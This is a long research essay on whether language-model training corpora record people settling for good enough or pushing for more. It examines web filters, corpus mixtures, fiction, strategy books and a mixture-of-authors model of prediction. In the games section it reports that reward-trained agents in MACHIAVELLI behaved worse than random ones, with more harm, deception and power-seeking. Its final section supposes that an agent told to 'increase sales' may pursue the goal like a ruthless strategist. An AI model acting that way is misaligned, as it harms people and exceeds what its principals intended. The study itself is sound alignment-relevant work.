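Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, they tried to restore some of the missing material by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each piece of a mathematical web page. They then trained a small model on both the pages and the reconstructed thoughts. It scored 25.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 percent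 for a model trained on the same amount of raw text.

Part of that gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's clear explanations. When Ruan and colleagues trained the small model on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages instead, it reached 19.4 percent. But the small model also improved over at least three rounds when it wrote the thoughts itself, without a stronger model's help. Finished pages therefore seem to leave out reasoning that a learner can use.

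The reconstructed thoughts still lack the parts that matter most for satisficing, which are the false starts and the decision to stop. Ruan and colleagues asked for the reasoning behind each claim and describe the results as having a "consistent and clean form". One problem is to find two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. The trained model writes the difference as 2n + 1, finds that n is 17, and answers 324 without making a mistake. A person might have tried a few squares first, or given up and looked at the answer. A model could invent a messier search, but its stopping point would be a guess, because the text doesn't show when the author stopped.

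Some writing does record how people reached a choice. In a long forum thread about a broken printer, people try one fix after another until something works, and a wiki page's edit history shows each version and when people stopped editing.

### Writers stop at good enough too

Someone who thinks text makes models moderate can reply that writers satisfice too. They hand in reports because the deadline has come, and they post a great deal of writing online without revising it. On this view, nearly every document records some moderation in how it was written, even if it describes people who refused to settle for good enough.

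Much of the text on the web was plausibly never revised, though nobody knows how much. Research on image captions offers some indirect support for this. Kamath and colleagues point out that "six cats" usually tells a reader little more than "a group of cats" but requires the writer to count them. For the same set of images, some instructions elicited two to three times as many counts and spatial descriptions as others. Caption writers apparently stop when the caption is good enough for its purpose, and do more when asked.

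Grice's maxim looks rather like an aspiration level, since a speaker who follows it is informative enough and then stops. So people may leave their good enough choices out of their stories partly because they are content with a good enough story. But Kamath and colleagues also draw on a theory in which speakers weigh the information they convey against the effort it takes. Such speakers are maximizing, with effort taken into account, and captions fit this theory as well as they fit satisficing.

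Stopping at a deadline isn't quite satisficing either. A journalist who files her article at noon, whatever state it's in, has limited her effort without setting a standard. The online shoppers seem to have done the same by deciding in advance how many searches to make.

The reply is partly right, because a text predictor copies where writers stop, at least if developers' quality filters let enough hasty writing through. But the end of a post doesn't show why the writer stopped. She may have thought the answer was good enough, or she may have had to leave. A model that learns to write short answers also won't necessarily stop early when it searches for a flat. The reply is more convincing for a programmer's command log, because the programmer stops typing commands once the program runs well enough.

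## What developers collect, keep and discard

A model can learn from a piece of writing only if someone publishes it, a developer collects it, and it passes the developer's filters. A small minority of people publish most of the writing, and developers discard most of what they collect. Either fact could change how much satisficing ends up in the corpus.

### Who writes

On Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, about 10 million people a month wrote comments in 2021. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 percent of them wrote 84 percent of the comments, while about half wrote only one comment in the month. Bigger forums depended more on a small core of commenters. A formula fitted to the data gives about two comments per commenter per month in a forum with 100 commenters, and about eight in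 a forum with 100,000.

A small group of people produces much of Wikipedia. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2016) reports that 10,000 editors made a third of all edits and 2,005 people created half of the nearly 4.5 million English articles, while more than a billion people used the site without contributing. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, mentions a rule of thumb that about 90 percent of a site's users only read, so counting only commenters understates how unequal participation is.

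This inequality distorts the record of how people choose only if heavy commenters satisfice more or less often than everyone else. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30 percent of Reddit's most active fifth are maximizers, compared with 10 percent of the other commenters. Maximizers would then be 14 percent of commenters but would write about 27 percent of the comments, if they write as much as others in their group. Heavy commenters could easily be less likely to maximize, however, since someone who posts forty times a day probably isn't polishing each post.

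### Whose pages filters remove

Most public collections of web text come from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the web. Its archive is full of spam, menus and error messages, so developers clean it with simple rules and then often apply a quality filter.

To find out whose writing gets filtered out, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl. They used these pages to work out who ran each site, then ran another page from the same site through ten filters. Organizations ran three-quarters of the sites. Among individuals, the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, so people with their own websites are not a representative sample of the public.

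Lucy and colleagues found that filters generally favored individuals over organizations. They had expected the opposite, since organizations can afford editors. One set of rules, written for the 2021 model Gopher, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations'. Companies' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Occupation made a larger difference. One filter, modeled on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave high scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 percent of all pages eliminated 33 percent of home inspectors' pages, while 38 percent of news correspondents' pages scored in the top 10 percent. Pages by people in prestigious occupations generally scored slightly higher.

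The effect of this on the record of satisficing is unclear, because nobody has shown that correspondents keep looking for the best option more often than home inspectors do. Page length may matter more. Longer pages scored higher on all but one of the filters that used a trained model. If accounts of settling are usually shorter than accounts of a long search, filters will remove more of them, though no developer intends it. This is a guess, since Lucy and colleagues did not study how people in the texts made choices.

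### What the web contains

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, give the most detailed picture of the kinds of writing in a web corpus. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and reduced them to 200 billion by applying filtering rules and removing duplicates. They sorted the remaining pages into 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial, and separately into 24 topics.

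The corpus was too large to label by hand, so the researchers wrote definitions of the categories and had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label 100,000 pages. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels and ran it on the whole corpus. On pages that the large model had labeled with fairly high confidence, the small model assigned the same format 91.8 percent of the time. Each page gets only one format, even if it contains a news story followed by two hundred comments.

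Wettig and colleagues also examined how two popular quality filters change this corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter approximates a language model's ratings of pages' educational value. The filter from DCLM, a project that compares ways of building training sets, scores text by its resemblance to a set of good examples, most of them conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. With each filter, they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, about 15 percent of the corpus. The table shows the share of tokens in eleven of the formats before and after filtering.

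| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
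| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Expert writing is a small part of the unfiltered text, as the first column shows. Academic writing and knowledge articles (encyclopedia entries and similar pages) together make up 6.3 percent. Blogs, comment sections, reviews and question-and-answer forums, where people mostly write informally and on their own behalf, make up 34 percent. Creative writing, which includes stories, poems and song lyrics, makes up only 1.9 percent, although this excludes any books that developers add separately.

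### Two filters that disagree

A developer's choice between the two filters affects the mix of writing a model is trained on. FineWeb-Edu reduces blogs, comments, reviews and question-and-answer forums from 34 percent of the text to 22 percent, while DCLM raises them to 42 percent. DCLM also nearly triples the share of creative writing and doubles the share of speech transcripts, such as interviews and podcasts, from 2.5 to 5.1 percent. FineWeb-Edu raises academic writing and knowledge articles to 25 percent, compared with 12 percent under DCLM.

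The table also shows that FineWeb-Edu kept about 15 percent of all the text, but more than 60 percent of that in knowledge articles and only about 2 percent of that in user reviews. On these rough figures, the selection weight for knowledge articles was at least 30 times that for user reviews, compared with 20 times in the earlier invented example of people writing about settling and searching. A single filtering step can therefore distort the mix of formats in a corpus as much as reporting bias was assumed to distort the record in that example.

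The two filters have more similar effects on topics. Pages about home and hobbies, food and dining, and travel made up 12.8 percent of the unfiltered corpus and a little under 6 percent after either filter. People write about renting flats, buying appliances and picking restaurants on these pages, the everyday choices where satisficing seems most likely. Science and technology rose from 4.1 percent to 15.8 percent with FineWeb-Edu and 8.4 percent with DCLM.

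The filters select for more than format and topic. Wettig and colleagues trained models on pages chosen at random, but in the same proportions of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's improvement on a set of nine tests but only 35 percent of DCLM's, so most of DCLM's benefit seems to come from which pages it picks within a category. DCLM keeps plenty of blogs, but they may be unusual ones. Its examples of good text are mostly a chatbot's answers, so it might well give higher scores to bloggers who explain their reasons at length than to bloggers who mention in passing that they bought something and it was fine.

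Developers usually judge a filter by how well the resulting models do on tests, and the best text to keep depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues predicted the best mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The MMLU mixture was 16.8 percent academic writing and contained almost no user reviews, while the HellaSwag mixture was 31.5 percent personal blogs and 20.2 percent tutorials. A developer who cared more about everyday common sense than about exams would therefore end up with more writing about ordinary life in the corpus, even without considering satisficing.

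Both filters remain in use. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mixture that is about 80 percent web text and combines pages chosen by each filter. Its developers did not remove the overlap, so a page that scores well on both can appear twice. DCLM's own published dataset is more selective than Wettig and colleagues' version, keeping only the top 10 percent of pages according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

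### An open mixture in full

Developers add other material to the web pages and decide how much of each source to use. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes these decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the makeup of Dolma 3 Mix, the 5.9 trillion tokens used in the main stage of training for the institute's Olmo 3 models.

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% |
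| Academic documents in PDF form | 13.6% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.56% |
| Papers with their mathematical notation preserved | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

The mixture is still in use. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) trained a new family of experimental models on it in the same proportions. Wikipedia's few thousand prolific authors have little direct influence on the mixture because Wikipedia supplies fewer than one in 2,000 of its tokens.

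The institute began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about language, length, repetition and spam reduced them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mixture drew on 3.15 billion, just over 1 percent of the original. Many of the discarded documents were copies, spam or pages in other languages, so the drop in document count doesn't measure how much of what people had to say was lost.

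The institute gave some of the surviving pages more weight than others. It scored them with a quality filter trained on chatbot conversations and on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Within each topic, it dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. To balance the topics, the researchers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on a set of test questions. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. Nobody was selecting for or against satisficing, but pages that help a model answer test questions are seldom about everyday choices, such as which café to go to.

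Language models wrote some of the training text. After the main stage of training, the Olmo 3 models trained on another 100 billion tokens meant to improve particular skills. About 58 percent of these tokens come from datasets that the developers label synthetic, meaning that models wrote or rewrote much of the text. One of these datasets contains questions and answers made from Reddit material. About 8 percent of the tokens are step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other language models.

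This reasoning is a small part of the total, but it matters for the argument about moderation. Unlike most published human writing, it can show the search that led to an answer and the point at which the model treats its answer as good enough. If a new model learns from this text when to stop searching, it is copying other models' habits, which may differ from people's.

Training mixtures also vary a good deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35 percent came from the English-language web, 5 percent from the web in other languages, 35.5 percent from code and 23.9 percent from science and technical material. The developers trained on their code more than twice on average and on their English web pages about one and a half times. Code's share of Beam's mixture is about five times its share of Dolma 3, but finished programs, like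 finished essays, seldom show how their authors decided to stop.

### What other developers disclose

Dolma 3 is unusual because it is public. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation for 41 language model releases against 24 disclosure standards. Only three releases met the standard for breaking down the corpus by type of material, and all three came from projects that also share their data or the means to reproduce it. None of the 27 releases that shared little beyond the model's weights met that standard.

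Developers are not steadily becoming more open. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the later one disclosed less in 11 cases and more in six. Meta, for example, named the sources of its first Llama model's training data and gave the proportion of each, but its later reports give only broader descriptions or categories. The audit covered models that anyone can download, so it doesn't include Claude or GPT.

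Developers have reasons to keep their training data secret, since a competitor could copy a good mixture and a list of sources could help copyright holders sue. The copyright lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how hard it can be to get this information. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the makeup of several training mixtures, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing about it when the judge ruled on the main copyright question that June.

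The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) explains why one leading developer, Anthropic, wanted books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Engineers looked at the books' languages, subjects and authors, chose subsets, and tested what happened when they trained on more, fewer or different books.

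According to the order, Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly because its customers wanted Claude to write accurately and compellingly. Such books had well-checked facts, organized analysis and absorbing stories. An internal document described the goal as "good writing" that "an editor would approve of". The judge observed that Anthropic could have managed without books, for example by paying staff to write good examples, but this would have cost more.

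So at least one leading developer looked for text that had been through a demanding selection process. Such books can teach a model a high standard of finished prose but, like other revised writing, they don't show how their writers decided that a draft was good enough. Anthropic used only a fraction of its scanned books in each of the two mixtures described in the order, and the order doesn't show how those books compared in quantity with web pages or code.

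The pirated libraries contained more nonfiction than fiction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites counts of about 1.9 million nonfiction books and 750,000 works of fiction for LibGen, one of the collections that Anthropic downloaded. Academic publishers such as Springer and Oxford University Press dominate the nonfiction. Developers choose which books to train on, so fiction might make up a larger share of their training data than of these libraries.

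### What a format label leaves out

All of these figures describe kinds of documents, and a document's format is weak evidence of how the people in it behave. One user review may come from a man who bought the first tent he saw and is happy with it, and another from a man who returned six before finding the right one. Wettig and colleagues' classifier would give both reviews the same label. An encyclopedia article can describe a conqueror or a village that has farmed the same way for centuries. A physics paper counts as expert writing, but its authors may have stopped taking measurements once the result was clear enough to publish.

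FineWeb-Edu's filter removes nearly all user reviews, but reviews made up only 1.9 percent of the text before filtering, so the loss would be small even if every review described someone settling for a good enough purchase. Blogs made up 22.9 percent, so the choice of which blogs to keep matters much more, but the format figures can't show which ones a filter keeps.

No audit found so far labels text by whether the people in it satisfice, but Wettig and colleagues' method could probably be adapted for this. Researchers would have a large model mark whether a passage describes a choice, whether it shows why the person stopped looking, and whether the writer treats stopping as sensible or as a mistake. They would then train a small model to apply those labels to a whole corpus. The reason for stopping would be the hardest to label because so much writing gives only the outcome, and many passages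 would need an "undetermined" label.

Such an audit could measure what filters do by comparing the share of satisficing in a corpus before and after filtering, as Wettig and colleagues did with the shares of blogs and reviews. It would not show whether text contains as much satisficing as life does, since that would also require knowing how often people satisfice in life.

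## How goals are pursued in fiction, strategy writing and professional advice

People who suspect that text exaggerates ruthlessness are probably thinking of genres such as novels about schemers, strategy books and business advice. These genres differ a good deal. A genre can also show moderation in one respect, such as keeping goals limited, but little in others, such as stopping when a result is good enough or respecting norms.

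### Storytelling in a web corpus

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the first detailed study of storytelling in a training corpus. The researchers took three-sentence passages from an earlier version of Dolma, which has about 3 trillion tokens. They sampled web pages, news, encyclopedia articles, Reddit posts and old books, and left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. The final sample has about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

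One researcher rated 400 passages by hand, and others checked part of the work. A large language model then rated 25,000 passages, and the researchers trained two small models on its labels to rate the rest. Five ratings, each from 1 to 5, concern agency. They measure how far a passage shows events through a character's eyes, and how central the character's feelings, thoughts, changes of condition and conflicts are. Other measures cover the setting and how events follow from one another. On conflict, the small models agreed with the human ratings almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect).

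The study doesn't show how much of the corpus is narrative, because the researchers drew about three-quarters of their sample from passages that an earlier program had marked as probably narrative. Even in this sample, the agency ratings clustered near 1, the bottom of the scale. Most web text isn't about anyone pursuing a goal at all, and passages in which somebody visibly wants something or struggles for it are presumably even rarer in the full corpus than in the sample.

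Reddit posts and old books scored high on conflict, and Wikipedia scored low. Pages about crime and law also scored high, but they mostly described conflict from the outside. One passage Johnson and colleagues chose to illustrate an extreme score is a court report about a woman found guilty of punching another woman, so a model trained on it learns about the conviction as well as the punch.

None of these ratings measures ruthlessness. The conflict scale includes disagreements about which road to take and even struggles with technology. Goals count toward the rating for thoughts, so nobody recorded whether a character reached a goal or stopped short of it. The event counts also leave out anything that didn't happen, so they would exclude a sentence like "She didn't visit any more flats", even though writers often describe satisficing this way.

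Creative writing passages varied as much as the whole sample did, while technical documentation varied about a third as much. A developer who wanted more stories about moderate people therefore couldn't get them just by adding creative writing.

### Romance in an early book collection

Creative writing makes up only about 2 percent of web text, but developers have often added books to their training data. More than thirty models, including Google's BERT and early versions of GPT, were trained on BookCorpus, an early collection of free books by self-published authors on the website Smashwords. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) documented its contents and compared it with BookCorpusOpen, a larger replacement from 2020, and with everything listed publicly on Smashwords in 2021.

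| Genre | BookCorpus | BookCorpusOpen | All listed books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Thriller | 5.9% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| Mystery | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Horror | 4.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Adventure | 3.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Historical | 1.6% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

Romance was the largest genre in all three. BookCorpus had more than four romances for every thriller, and nearly as many vampire novels as thrillers. The percentages include duplicates, and only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique.

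The fiction in this corpus was mostly not about scheming strategists. The heroine of a romance usually has a narrow goal, one relationship, and she stops when she reaches it, shortly before the book ends. But she may well have left an adequate fiancé along the way, and the author expects readers to be glad she did. Romance is therefore a poor place to learn satisficing, even though its characters do not want to take over the world. Its treatment of norms varies. Bandy and Vincent point to one book tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female", and a suitor in such a book could easily succeed by ignoring a refusal.

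A few prolific authors may also have had a large influence. Among the free books on Smashwords, the top 10 percent of authors wrote 59 percent of the words. If BookCorpus followed the same pattern, about 350 people wrote most of it.

BookCorpus is now mainly of historical interest. It had fewer than a billion words, and current models train on trillions.

### Why characters keep trying

Psychologists in the 1970s tried to describe what listeners expect of a story by writing "story grammars", rules for which parts a story has and in what order. In the version Stein (1978) describes in *How Children Understand Stories*, a story opens with a setting, and then something happens that gives the main character a goal. The character tries to achieve it, succeeds or fails, and reacts. A storyteller can leave out some of these parts, but a complete episode needs a reason for acting, an attempt and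 an outcome.

Many fictional characters seem driven because an episode needs a goal or a conflict. "A man ate a sandwich" isn't an episode until we know that he was hungry, or that the sandwich belonged to someone else. If his first attempt to get what he wants works, the episode is over, so an author who wants a longer story has to make him fail or give him something new to want.

In a picture book that psychologists often use in research, a boy's frog escapes, and he looks for it in his bedroom, in a hole, in a tree, from the back of a deer and finally in a pond, where he finds it. *Context effects*, a study of storytelling in autistic people and their relatives, scored how many parts of this story people mentioned. Five of the eight possible points were for the searches. Someone who said only that a boy lost his frog at home and then found it would have scored three.

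The boy wants one frog and stops looking when he has it, so his goal is very limited. But he keeps searching even after an owl chases him and he falls off a cliff. Easy searches didn't become stories, so a reader might wrongly conclude that people are extraordinarily persistent.

Suppose each attempt at finding something has an even chance of success, so people need two attempts on average. If they tell the story only when it took three or more, they will tell stories about a quarter of their searches, and those searches will average four attempts. The people in the stories are as determined as anyone else but had worse luck. A model that learned persistence from these stories would overestimate how many attempts people usually make, though it might still learn correctly that people stop once they find what they wanted.

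Retelling may add to this effect. According to Stein, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett found in 1932 that people added and dropped details when they recalled a story. Story grammars predict that such changes bring the story closer to the expected pattern. If that also happens when people tell their own life stories, a woman who drifted into accounting may eventually describe it as something she set out to do.

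*When all children comprehend*, a review of research on how children follow stories, lists abandonment as a possible outcome of a character's attempt, alongside success, failure and taking up the goal again. The grammar also sets no lower limit on the size of a goal. In Stein's example, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", Goldilocks wants some porridge and somewhere to rest. In the usual telling, she rejects what is too hot or too cold and takes what is "just right". That sounds like a satisficer's threshold, although the bowl she accepts is the last of three, so we don't learn whether she would have tried a fourth. Her goals are modest and she stops when she has enough, but she breaks norms by trespassing and eating someone else's food.

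### Ambition and its punishment

Storytellers often judge what their characters do. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) describes teaching morals as one of the most important purposes of storytelling. A model trained on such stories may therefore learn about ruthless behavior together with the reasons to avoid it.

Shakespeare's *Macbeth* is probably the best-known example in English. Three witches tell Macbeth, a Scottish nobleman, that he will be king. On the night he means to murder King Duncan, he changes his mind and tells his wife, "We will proceed no further in this business." Duncan has just honored him and people think well of him, and for a moment he has enough and wants to enjoy it. Lady Macbeth talks him out of it, and he kills Duncan and takes the throne. He then has his friend Banquo murdered, because the witches promised that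 Banquo's descendants would be kings, and later has the wife and children of another nobleman, Macduff, killed. Lady Macbeth loses her mind and dies, and Macduff kills Macbeth.

Macbeth clearly violates norms, but his failure to stop is more interesting, because his original goal was limited to one crown and he gets it in the second act. After that he wants to be safe, and he never decides how much safety would be enough. Each murder gives him more people to fear, so protecting the crown takes far more killing than his original goal seemed to require.

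Shakespeare punishes Macbeth's pursuit of power, but he doesn't show that moderation is rewarded. Banquo hears the witches' prophecy too, commits no crime to fulfil it, and is killed halfway through the play. Shakespeare mainly condemns murder and betrayal rather than wanting the throne, since Duncan's son Malcolm takes it at the end with an army behind him.

Many authors praise characters who refuse to stop, such as the detective who won't drop a case or the boxer who gets up again. These characters usually have narrow goals and use more or less fair methods. I suspect fiction teaches respect for norms much more reliably than stopping when one has enough, but I know of no count of how often authors reward or punish characters for either.

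The play's verdict on Macbeth may also be less useful to a text predictor than to an audience. Most of his punishment comes near the end. A model that continues the play from the middle should have him commit another murder, because that is what comes next.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares story morals written by people and by language models, points out that readers may draw different lessons from the same story depending on their culture and values. One reader of *Macbeth* may learn not to be ambitious, and another not to trust prophecies.

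Fiction writers also make particular kinds of people ruthless. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* reports that villainy and physical action belong mostly to male characters, and that writers present women as more passive in relationships with men. This pattern is itself a bias, and it also suggests that a model could learn how villains behave without generalizing that behavior to people as a whole.

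### Games that reward harm

Text adventures often include no moral judgment of the player's actions. The player types what to do and reads what happens, and points measure progress. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labeled 25 such games from Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked actions as good or bad, noted whether they affected the player or others, and graded them from 1 to 3, with theft a 2 and murder a 3. An action with a bad side counted as bad even if something else might justify it.

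The games gave points for some cruel acts, such as gruesomely killing a lizard, but not for others, such as blowing pepper in a butler's face. In walkthroughs written by experts, which are instructions for reaching the full score quickly, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. The experts had mostly avoided unnecessary harm, so this figure reflects what the games required more than what players enjoyed.

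Hendrycks and colleagues also tested an agent that used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to suggest actions. It averaged 3.13 points of harm to others per game session and gained 3.7 percent of the available score. When the researchers effectively banned every action they had labeled immoral, harm fell to 0.13 points and the agent still gained 3.5 percent, so nearly all the earlier harm had been unnecessary for a score at that level. But these agents made little progress in the games, and the experts' complete walkthroughs averaged 14.12 points of harm, so winning may require some harm.

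Pan and colleagues released a larger collection, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games written by people, with more than half a million scenes. A language model labeled the scenes for behavior such as harm, deception and seeking power. Agents trained to score highly tended to behave worse than agents that chose at random, though the researchers could steer agents toward less harm. Today's models are far more capable than the agents in either study, so the results are now mostly useful as descriptions of the games.

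Games with branching stories also distort the record in a way that novels don't. The writer has to script both the kind option and the cruel one, so each appears in the text once, even if nine players in ten choose to be kind. A reader of the whole script would learn which choices were available but little about which ones people make. Walkthroughs do record choices, but they describe maximizing because they are instructions for getting the maximum score.

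### Books of strategy

Strategy writing has the weakest claim to respecting norms. In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli advises rulers to break their promises when keeping them would be harmful. He also tells them to avoid being hated, mainly by leaving their subjects' property and women alone, but the reason he gives is the ruler's own safety.

Even so, strategists often advise stopping. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who wrote *On War* in the early nineteenth century, argued that an attacker usually grows weaker as he advances, because his supply lines lengthen and he leaves troops behind as garrisons. In his view, a good general stops before reaching the point beyond which a counterattack could ruin him.

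This is maximizing that accounts for the drawbacks of continuing, like the shopper in the earlier table who demanded more when searching got easier. A general whose supplies never ran short would have no reason to stop where Clausewitz tells him to. A model could learn from *On War* to be cautious when it is weak and to keep going when it is strong, which is nearly the opposite of what people hope for from moderation. It could also learn the more useful habit of stopping once its goal is met, since Clausewitz insists that war should serve a political purpose. A ruler who fights for one province has a reason to make peace once he has it.

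### Contracts, recipes and self-help

Much professional writing is about pursuing a goal within limits set by somebody else. A client might give an advertising agency $50,000 and ask for as many new customers as possible. The budget restricts what the agency can do, but no number of customers counts as enough. Similarly, in many business plans, the goal has a limited scope and people are expected to follow the law, but the aim is to achieve as much as possible within those limits.

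Contracts more often specify what is enough. A builder who agrees to put up a garage to a certain specification by March has done the job when the garage meets it, and the customer can't demand a better one for the same price. Negligence law similarly requires reasonable care rather than the greatest possible care. Legal writing may contain more explicit satisficing standards than any other genre. But a lawyer arguing in court tries to win as much as she can for one side, so like the chess master, she pursues a limited goal as hard as the rules allow.

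Instructions also tend to include a stopping point. In a recipe, the cook bakes a cake until a skewer comes out clean, and a repair guide ends when the tap no longer drips. Johnson and colleagues found that tutorials scored high on concrete language and low on most other narrative measures, so a study of stories would largely miss them. But tutorials plainly record people aiming at a result and stopping when they reach it, and a model could learn a great deal about stopping from them. Both of the popular quality filters discussed earlier increase tutorials' share of the corpus.

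Self-help is harder to characterize because its advice conflicts. Some authors tell readers to get up at five and double their income, while others tell perfectionists to lower their standards. The British pediatrician Donald Winnicott popularized the phrase "the good-enough mother." Advice is also hard to use as evidence of behavior, because people seldom need to be told to do what they already do. If many books urge readers to be more ambitious, many readers are probably not very ambitious. A model that took the advice literally would learn to push harder, while one that accounted for the intended audience might learn that most people settle for less. Most self-help covers personal goals and lawful ways of reaching them, though business books about famously harsh founders can be more permissive about methods.

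These are judgments about what the genres usually ask for, not counts of how often each one recommends stopping.

### Office email

Office email comes closer to ordinary behavior than the writing discussed so far, which was meant for publication or for a client, because people send email to get something done. Most of it stays private, but the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released a large amount from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The version researchers commonly use has about half a million messages from around 150 people, many of them senior managers. At least one public training corpus, the Pile, included it.

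Someone who writes "looks fine, send it" in an email is settling for good enough. She had no reason to make the decision interesting, and the earlier messages may show the drafts she turned down. Published essays and books leave out this information. Email also shows the limits people work under, since much of it is about deadlines, approvals and who is allowed to sign.

The Enron emails became public only because of a scandal, so they are not a random sample of office life. People may also have kept their worst plans off email. And individual employees could satisfice, approving spreadsheets that were good enough and aiming only to get home by six, while the company was hiding its debts.

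## What a text predictor learns from a selected record

Because training scores each prediction separately, a model trained on office email, romances and war manuals learns what comes next given what came before, and doesn't end up behaving like an average of their authors. Its predictions after "Dear Grandma" should fit a very different kind of writer than its predictions after "We cross the river at dawn." How much a skewed corpus matters therefore depends partly on how much a passage reveals about its author.

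### A mixture of authors

Suppose the authors in a corpus fall into a few kinds, such as ordinary shoppers and strategists. A good predictor's probability for some behavior is then

$$P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{context})=\sum_{\text{author}}P(\text{author}\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{author, context}).$$

The first factor is the chance that this kind of author wrote the passage so far. The second is the chance that such an author would continue with this behavior. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and stresses that a language model learns to mimic a group of people rather than any one person. A real model only approximates the ideal predictions that the formula describes, and it needn't contain anything like a list of author types.

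A good predictor reproduces the mix of behaviors in a context rather than their average. If half the authors stop after two flats and half after ten, it splits its probability between two and ten and gives almost none to six. The same holds for whole texts, because each sentence the program generates becomes part of the context for the next one. If strategists have a 5 percent chance at the start, about one generated text in twenty should sound like a strategist throughout, rather than all twenty sounding slightly strategic.

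### Too many strategists, or too few ordinary choices

A corpus can contain too much text by one kind of author. For example, strategists might make up 5 percent of people but write 50 percent of the corpus, so the odds that a strategist wrote a given passage start at 1 to 1. If an ordinary author is 20 times as likely as a strategist to write a passage about a broken kettle, the odds for that passage fall to 1 to 20, and the model gives a 1/21, or 4.8 percent, probability that a strategist wrote it. In a corpus that matched the population, the odds would start at 1 to 19 and fall to 1 to 380, a probability of 0.3 percent.

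| What the passage gives away | Strategists' chance, skewed corpus | Strategists' chance, representative corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% |
| One clue, 20 to 1 for an ordinary author | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Two independent clues of that strength | 0.25% | 0.013% |

The odds remain 19 times too high in every row, but the error matters less with each clue. Suppose strategists keep pushing for more in 90 percent of cases and ordinary authors do so in 10 percent. With no clues, the model predicts a 50 percent chance of pushing for more, when the correct figure is 14 percent. With one clue, it predicts 13.8 percent, and the correct figure is 10.2 percent.

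Enough context largely corrects this kind of skew. But an AI agent may start with a single instruction, such as "increase sales", which gives little evidence about what sort of person would carry it out, and that evidence may favor the strategist.

Context can't correct for choices that people don't write about. Suppose a blogger buys the first decent thing she sees nine times in ten and posts only about the tenth purchase, which she researched for a week. Another blogger researches everything she buys and posts just as often. Because their blogs could be identical, a model could identify the first blogger with complete confidence and still be wrong about how she shops.

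The second factor in the formula has changed. The model learns how this author behaves in the cases she writes about, so the selection weight applies even within a single context. If she never writes about her easy purchases, neither more of her posts nor a larger model will reveal them.

A model could learn from other text, such as consumer surveys or the jokes about toaster spreadsheets, that most people don't research kettles. But training doesn't reward applying that knowledge when the model continues her blog, because her next post will also be about a carefully researched purchase. A model that corrected for the purchases missing from the blog would predict her posts less accurately, so training would penalize it more.

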